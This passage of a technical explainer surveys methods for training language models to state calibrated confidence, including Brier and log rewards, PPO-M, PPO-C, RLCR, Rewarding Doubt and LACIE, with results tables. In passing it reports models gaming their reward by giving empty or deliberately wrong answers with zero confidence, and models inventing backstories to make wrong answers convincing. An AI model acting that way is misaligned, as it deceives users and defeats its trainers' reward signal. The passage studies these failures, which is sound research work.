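where $y$ is 1 if the voter chose the second response and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the judge does best by stating the true share of voters, even though every vote it learns from is all or nothing. It works only if the votes are right on average. A slight preference that all voters shared would still teach the judge to say 100%.

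The table compares two small judges, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Squared error is the average squared difference between a judge's probability and the share of ten votes.

| Method | Gemma, ECE | Gemma, squared error | Qwen, ECE | Qwen, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| Untrained, token probability with a fitted temperature | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.117 |
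| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward clearly helped Qwen. For Gemma, a fitted temperature gave a slightly lower ECE than training with the reward, and so did asking the untrained model to reason before answering (0.087). The trained judge was still closer to the vote share on individual pairs, which matters more if its probabilities will be used as soft labels. Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Untrained Qwen gave the same verdict after the responses were swapped only 50% of the time, and the Brier reward raised that to 90%.

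The votes in these experiments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a variety of personas, so the judges learned a simulated spread of opinion. The researchers also compared the judges with people on a separate set of 1,000 examples, each rated by three annotators. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But a majority verdict doesn't record how divided the annotators were, so this comparison doesn't show whether the stated probabilities match human disagreement. The study measured the judge's stated confidence and did not use the judge to tune another model.

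### How well calibrated are reward models?

Most measurements from 2026 use benchmarks such as RewardBench, which treat one response as correct. A reward model that accurately predicts a split among raters can look underconfident on these benchmarks, as it can in tests against majority votes. The benchmarks therefore don't show whether the model has preserved the raters' uncertainty.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested Bradley–Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must find the best of four responses. The researchers converted each model's scores into probabilities and computed the expected calibration error (ECE). More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small mistake there can make a whole response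 wrong.

Two other papers report low calibration errors for reward models that learn from ordered ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench fell from 0.267 to 0.106 after training with the paper's method and to 0.052 after a further refinement, while accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. The baseline was apparently the original language model, not the same model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ordered ratings.

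*WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error below 0.03 for a reward model trained by ordinal regression. The researchers used half of the test data to fit a formula that converts reward gaps into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The low error shows that the gaps contain usable information about confidence, but not that they would be well calibrated without the fitted formula.

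A conversion like this may be inaccurate during the tuning it is meant to guide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same score can correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, so a single formula won't suit both. The language model's responses also change during reinforcement learning, which makes a formula fitted to its earlier responses less accurate. A developer would therefore have to check the reward model's calibration repeatedly during tuning and measure the tuned model's confidence separately. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of reward-model calibration on tuned language models to future work.

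## Can rewarding accurate confidence solve the problem without better labels?

Rewarding accurate confidence can largely solve the problem for questions with a checkable answer. A developer who knows only whether each answer was right or wrong can train a model to state 70% confidence when that is well founded, provided the reward has a suitable form. This training uses no preference labels, so their coarseness doesn't matter. When nobody can check the answer, the reward has to come from human or AI judgements, and the earlier problems return.

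### Why the form of the reward matters

Suppose a model dates the first printed Euclid to 1482, and answers like this are right 70% of the time. The model states a confidence $q$, and a checker marks the answer as right ($c = 1$) or wrong ($c = 0$). One simple reward is 1 minus the distance between $q$ and $c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

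This is linear in $q$, so, as with CATTO's loss term, the best confidence is always at one end of the scale. The model gets the most reward by stating 100% if $p$ is above one half and 0% if it is below.

Squaring the distance gives a Brier reward, which is highest on average at $q = p$, as calculated earlier. A logarithmic reward, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, has the same property. The table shows the expected rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

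| Stated confidence | Linear reward | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | No lower limit |

All three rewards use the same right-or-wrong check. With the Brier reward, raising the stated confidence from 70% to 100% adds 0.09 to the reward for each right answer and subtracts 0.51 for each wrong one. Over seven right answers and three wrong ones, the losses are more than twice the gains.

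The form of the reward also changes the effect of strong optimization. In preference training, a small $\beta$ pushes the model toward whichever wording scores higher. With a Brier reward, the expected score is highest when the model states 70% confidence, so stronger optimization moves its stated confidence closer to that figure.

### Two corrections to RLHF

Leng and colleagues designed two methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, to counter reward models' bias toward high confidence scores. Neither needs an answer key.

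PPO-M retrains the reward model on the same kind of copies that revealed the bias, which differ only in whether the stated confidence is high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy if raters chose the response, and below it if they rejected the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\big) - \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\big)$$

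Suppose raters chose 70% of a group of responses that the reward model can't distinguish. The loss is then smallest when the high-confidence copy scores 0.85 above the low-confidence one, so the reward gap preserves some gradation. But a model tuned on this reward still gets the highest reward by always stating high confidence for such responses. The loss also never compares a confidence of 7 with a 10, and the copies never include a 4, 5 or 6, so training gives the model little incentive to use the middle of the scale.

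Where datasets had quality scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. In mathematics data, close pairs often contained the same answer reached in different ways, so training on them would have penalized confidence in a correct answer. This is a good reason to filter, but filtering again removes the slight preferences.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during tuning. It removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

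$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

For a response one point above average, stating 100% adds a point to the reward, 50% adds nothing and 0% takes a point away. The reward is linear in $s$, so the model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one. If a response is barely above average, the incentive is weaker, but it still favors stating 100%. A reward model may also give a correct answer a low score because it is curt, so scoring above average isn't the same as being correct.

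The table compares both methods with ordinary PPO for Llama 3 8B, answering without reasoning first.

| Test | ECE, ordinary PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | Accuracy, ordinary PPO | Accuracy, PPO-M | Accuracy, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 76% | 77% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 47% | 47% | 45% |
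| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 11% | 12% | 10% |

ECE fell on every test for both the Llama model and Mistral 7B. But the Llama model's confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC across the six tests was 0.55 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. The improvement therefore came mainly from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model still stated about 91% confidence on average but got 10% of the answers right.

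Adding PPO-M's comparisons to DPO worked better. They raised the average AUROC of a DPO-trained Mistral 7B from 0.55 to 0.61, while further training on the same pairs without confidence scores left it at 0.54. So two-way comparisons can teach a model to distinguish somewhat better between its correct and incorrect answers when it states its confidence, though 0.61 is still low.

### Rewards that use the right answer

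The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR, adds a Brier term to the usual reward for being right:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the model states its true chance of being right, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. An answer with a 60% chance earns at most 0.36 on average, so the model also has a reason to pick the answer most likely to be right.

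Without the first term, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one creates a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, gets an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence gets 0. Trying to answer would yield a higher average reward only if the model had more than about a 65% chance of being right.

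The researchers compared these rewards by training Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last column gives the average ECE on six datasets from other sources.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
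| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with half a point for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Brier score alone | 0% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right or wrong, plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier score (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The RLCR result is the clearest evidence that a right-or-wrong check can be enough to teach graded confidence. With the ordinary reward, the model stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer. A reward that gives half a point for "I don't know" favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so it teaches the model to recognize only that threshold. The RLCR model used the full range of confidence, with many answers between 40% and 80%, so RLCR's reward reduced confidence clustering as well as overconfidence.

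The model trained on the Brier score alone exploited its reward as expected, giving empty or trivial answers with no confidence. The logarithmic version didn't do so on HotpotQA, but it did on an artificial task of guessing the next random draw after seeing up to five. It gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the RLCR version guessed right 34% of the time.

RLCR was about a point less accurate than ordinary training on HotpotQA and almost equally accurate on mathematics problems, where it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Instructing the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

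The results are weaker on unfamiliar questions, where the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 is about half that of the untrained model (0.40) but still high. On those datasets, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The newer Qwen3 8B also improved less on HotpotQA, from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.23 with RLCR.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoided the cheating problem in another way. Their model first writes its answer, which training then treats as fixed. Only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, earns a reward:

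$$R = \begin{cases} \log q & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \log(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The model can't gain by giving a worse answer, because the reward affects only how it states its confidence. The researchers limited $q$ to a range from slightly above 0 to slightly below 1, so that no penalty is infinite. They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and also tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and CommonsenseQA.

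| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63% | 63% |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 51% | 52% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 69% | 72% |

Before training, the model nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, but afterwards it used a much wider range. The improvement transferred only partly to CommonsenseQA, where the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but did not become better calibrated.

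A separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity reached an even lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.019), but it did worse on MedQA (0.210). Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA. The two methods had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, close to the untrained model's, and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54. The models trained with them answered fewer questions correctly, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results fit the view that rewards linear in confidence don't restore gradation.

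*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same idea by combining a Brier-type reward with the confidence a model states about both its reasoning and its answer.

### Turning scores into words

An RLCR model gives its confidence in a separate field after the answer, and the reward doesn't depend on how sure the answer sounds. The model could therefore write "It first appeared in print in 1482" with no hedging and then give a confidence score of 0.4. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, handle scores and wording in two stages.

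In the first stage, the model writes several responses to each prompt and gives every sentence a confidence score. The main aim is faithfulness, meaning the scores should match how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers repeatedly. The reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, so the method still uses an answer key.

The new element is a reward for self-judgement. The model predicts what share of its sentence scores are faithful, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

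$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the average for its prompt, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1 + Z$. Suppose 80% of the scores in each of two responses are faithful, but the model predicts 70% for the first and 20% for the second. $Z$ is 0.99 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so training reinforces the first more strongly. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, which prevents a model from earning it by correctly predicting that its scores are bad.

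In the second stage, another language model rewrites the response, using a choice of hedges for each score and details such as the intended reader and style. A developer can change the wording without repeating the expensive first stage. Rewriting separately also avoids a weakness of reinforcement learning, which can lead a model to keep repeating one hedge because measures of faithfulness don't penalize repetition.

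The self-judgement bonus improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the method kept its accuracy across ten tasks after training on one dataset. When people judged qualities such as naturalness, variety and helpfulness, they preferred its hedging to the strongest alternative's 96% of the time on average. Those ratings don't show whether readers would infer the right probability from the wording.

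### Listeners who accept and readers who forecast

Another approach rewards a model based on how its words affect a reader, which covers tone, supporting detail and hedges as well as stated numbers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found in *LACIE* that models often made wrong answers sound convincing by inventing backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in a theatre.

To build LACIE's training data, they had Mistral 7B answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model played a listener who doesn't know the answer. To make it judge only how sure the response sounded, the researchers deleted the answer itself from the text. The listener gave a probability of accepting the response, which they converted to "accept" if it was above the median of 0.66 and "reject" otherwise. They then ranked the outcomes for DPO:

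1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

This feedback is coarse, because a response that the listener would accept with probability 0.67 counts the same as one it would accept with probability 0.99. Suppose the three outcomes were worth 2, 1 and 0 points. A speaker with a chance $p$ of being right would expect $2p$ points from sounding sure enough to be accepted and $2 - p$ from sounding unsure. It would maximize its expected points by sounding sure whenever $p$ was above two-thirds and unsure otherwise, which requires only two levels of confidence.

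Even so, the training helped. Averaged over three base models, the listener's AUROC rose by 20.7 points on a 100-point scale, and its ECE fell by 7.8. Five people also judged Mistral 7B's answers to questions they didn't already know the answers to. Before training, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers and 31 of 37 right ones. After training, they accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers and 30 of 37 right ones. This test was small, and some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. On a larger set of questions, the trained model gave no answer 25% of the time, up from 1% before training.

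Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, use graded feedback instead. They turn a question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the subject. A simulated reader reads the model's paragraph, then gives a probability for each possible answer to the question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

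Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model's information supports probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under the logarithmic reward, a paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities scores −0.90 on average. A paragraph that leads the reader to put 98% on the first answer and 1% on each of the others scores −1.85. LACIE's listener might accept both paragraphs. The logarithmic reward is safer here than in RLCR because the developer chooses the question, so the model can't improve its score by substituting an answer it can predict is wrong.

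Before this training, the model has to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared in the samples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries, then applied the reader-based reward. In tests with people and with simulated readers, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies.

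This kind of calibration depends on the reader. If the simulated reader takes "very likely" to mean 70%, the model will learn to use stronger words for 90%, and a person who takes "very likely" to mean 90% may find the model overconfident. Training with several different readers might reduce this problem, but no single wording can suit people who interpret it very differently.

### When there is no answer to check

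RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt*, LACIE and the reader-based method all require the correct answer during training. Developers use human preferences most for requests without an answer key, such as advice, jokes and open-ended writing. Band and colleagues' results with biographies suggest that some of what a model learns on factual questions may carry over to factual claims in these responses, but transfer is incomplete even between sets of factual questions.

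A model's consistency can partly replace an answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many contradicted a given answer. They added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "possible" for 40–55% agreement and "likely" for 55–70%, then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. For OLMo 2 13B, the score for how well hedges matched the model's consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across three datasets.

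The method needs only prompts and the model, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the training data will label that date as "certain". Some of the hedged answers are also of little use to a reader, such as one stating that a named person is "unlikely" to have directed a film.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences. A proper scoring rule would then teach the model to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The judge approves 80% of the answers, so a model trained with a Brier reward learns to state 80% confidence, which matches its approval rate but is 20 points higher than its accuracy.

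Developers who combine a Brier reward with a preference reward also have to balance the two. The Brier term can subtract at most 1 point, while the OpenAssistant reward model scored plain answers about capitals 5.9 points above hedged ones. If confidence appears in the wording of an answer, a hedging penalty that large could easily outweigh the reward for honest doubt.

For a joke or a consoling message, the uncertainty may be entirely about what people prefer. A Brier reward could teach a model to state the chance that a reader will like its joke, but, as with judges trained on votes, it can't recover doubt that the labels never recorded.
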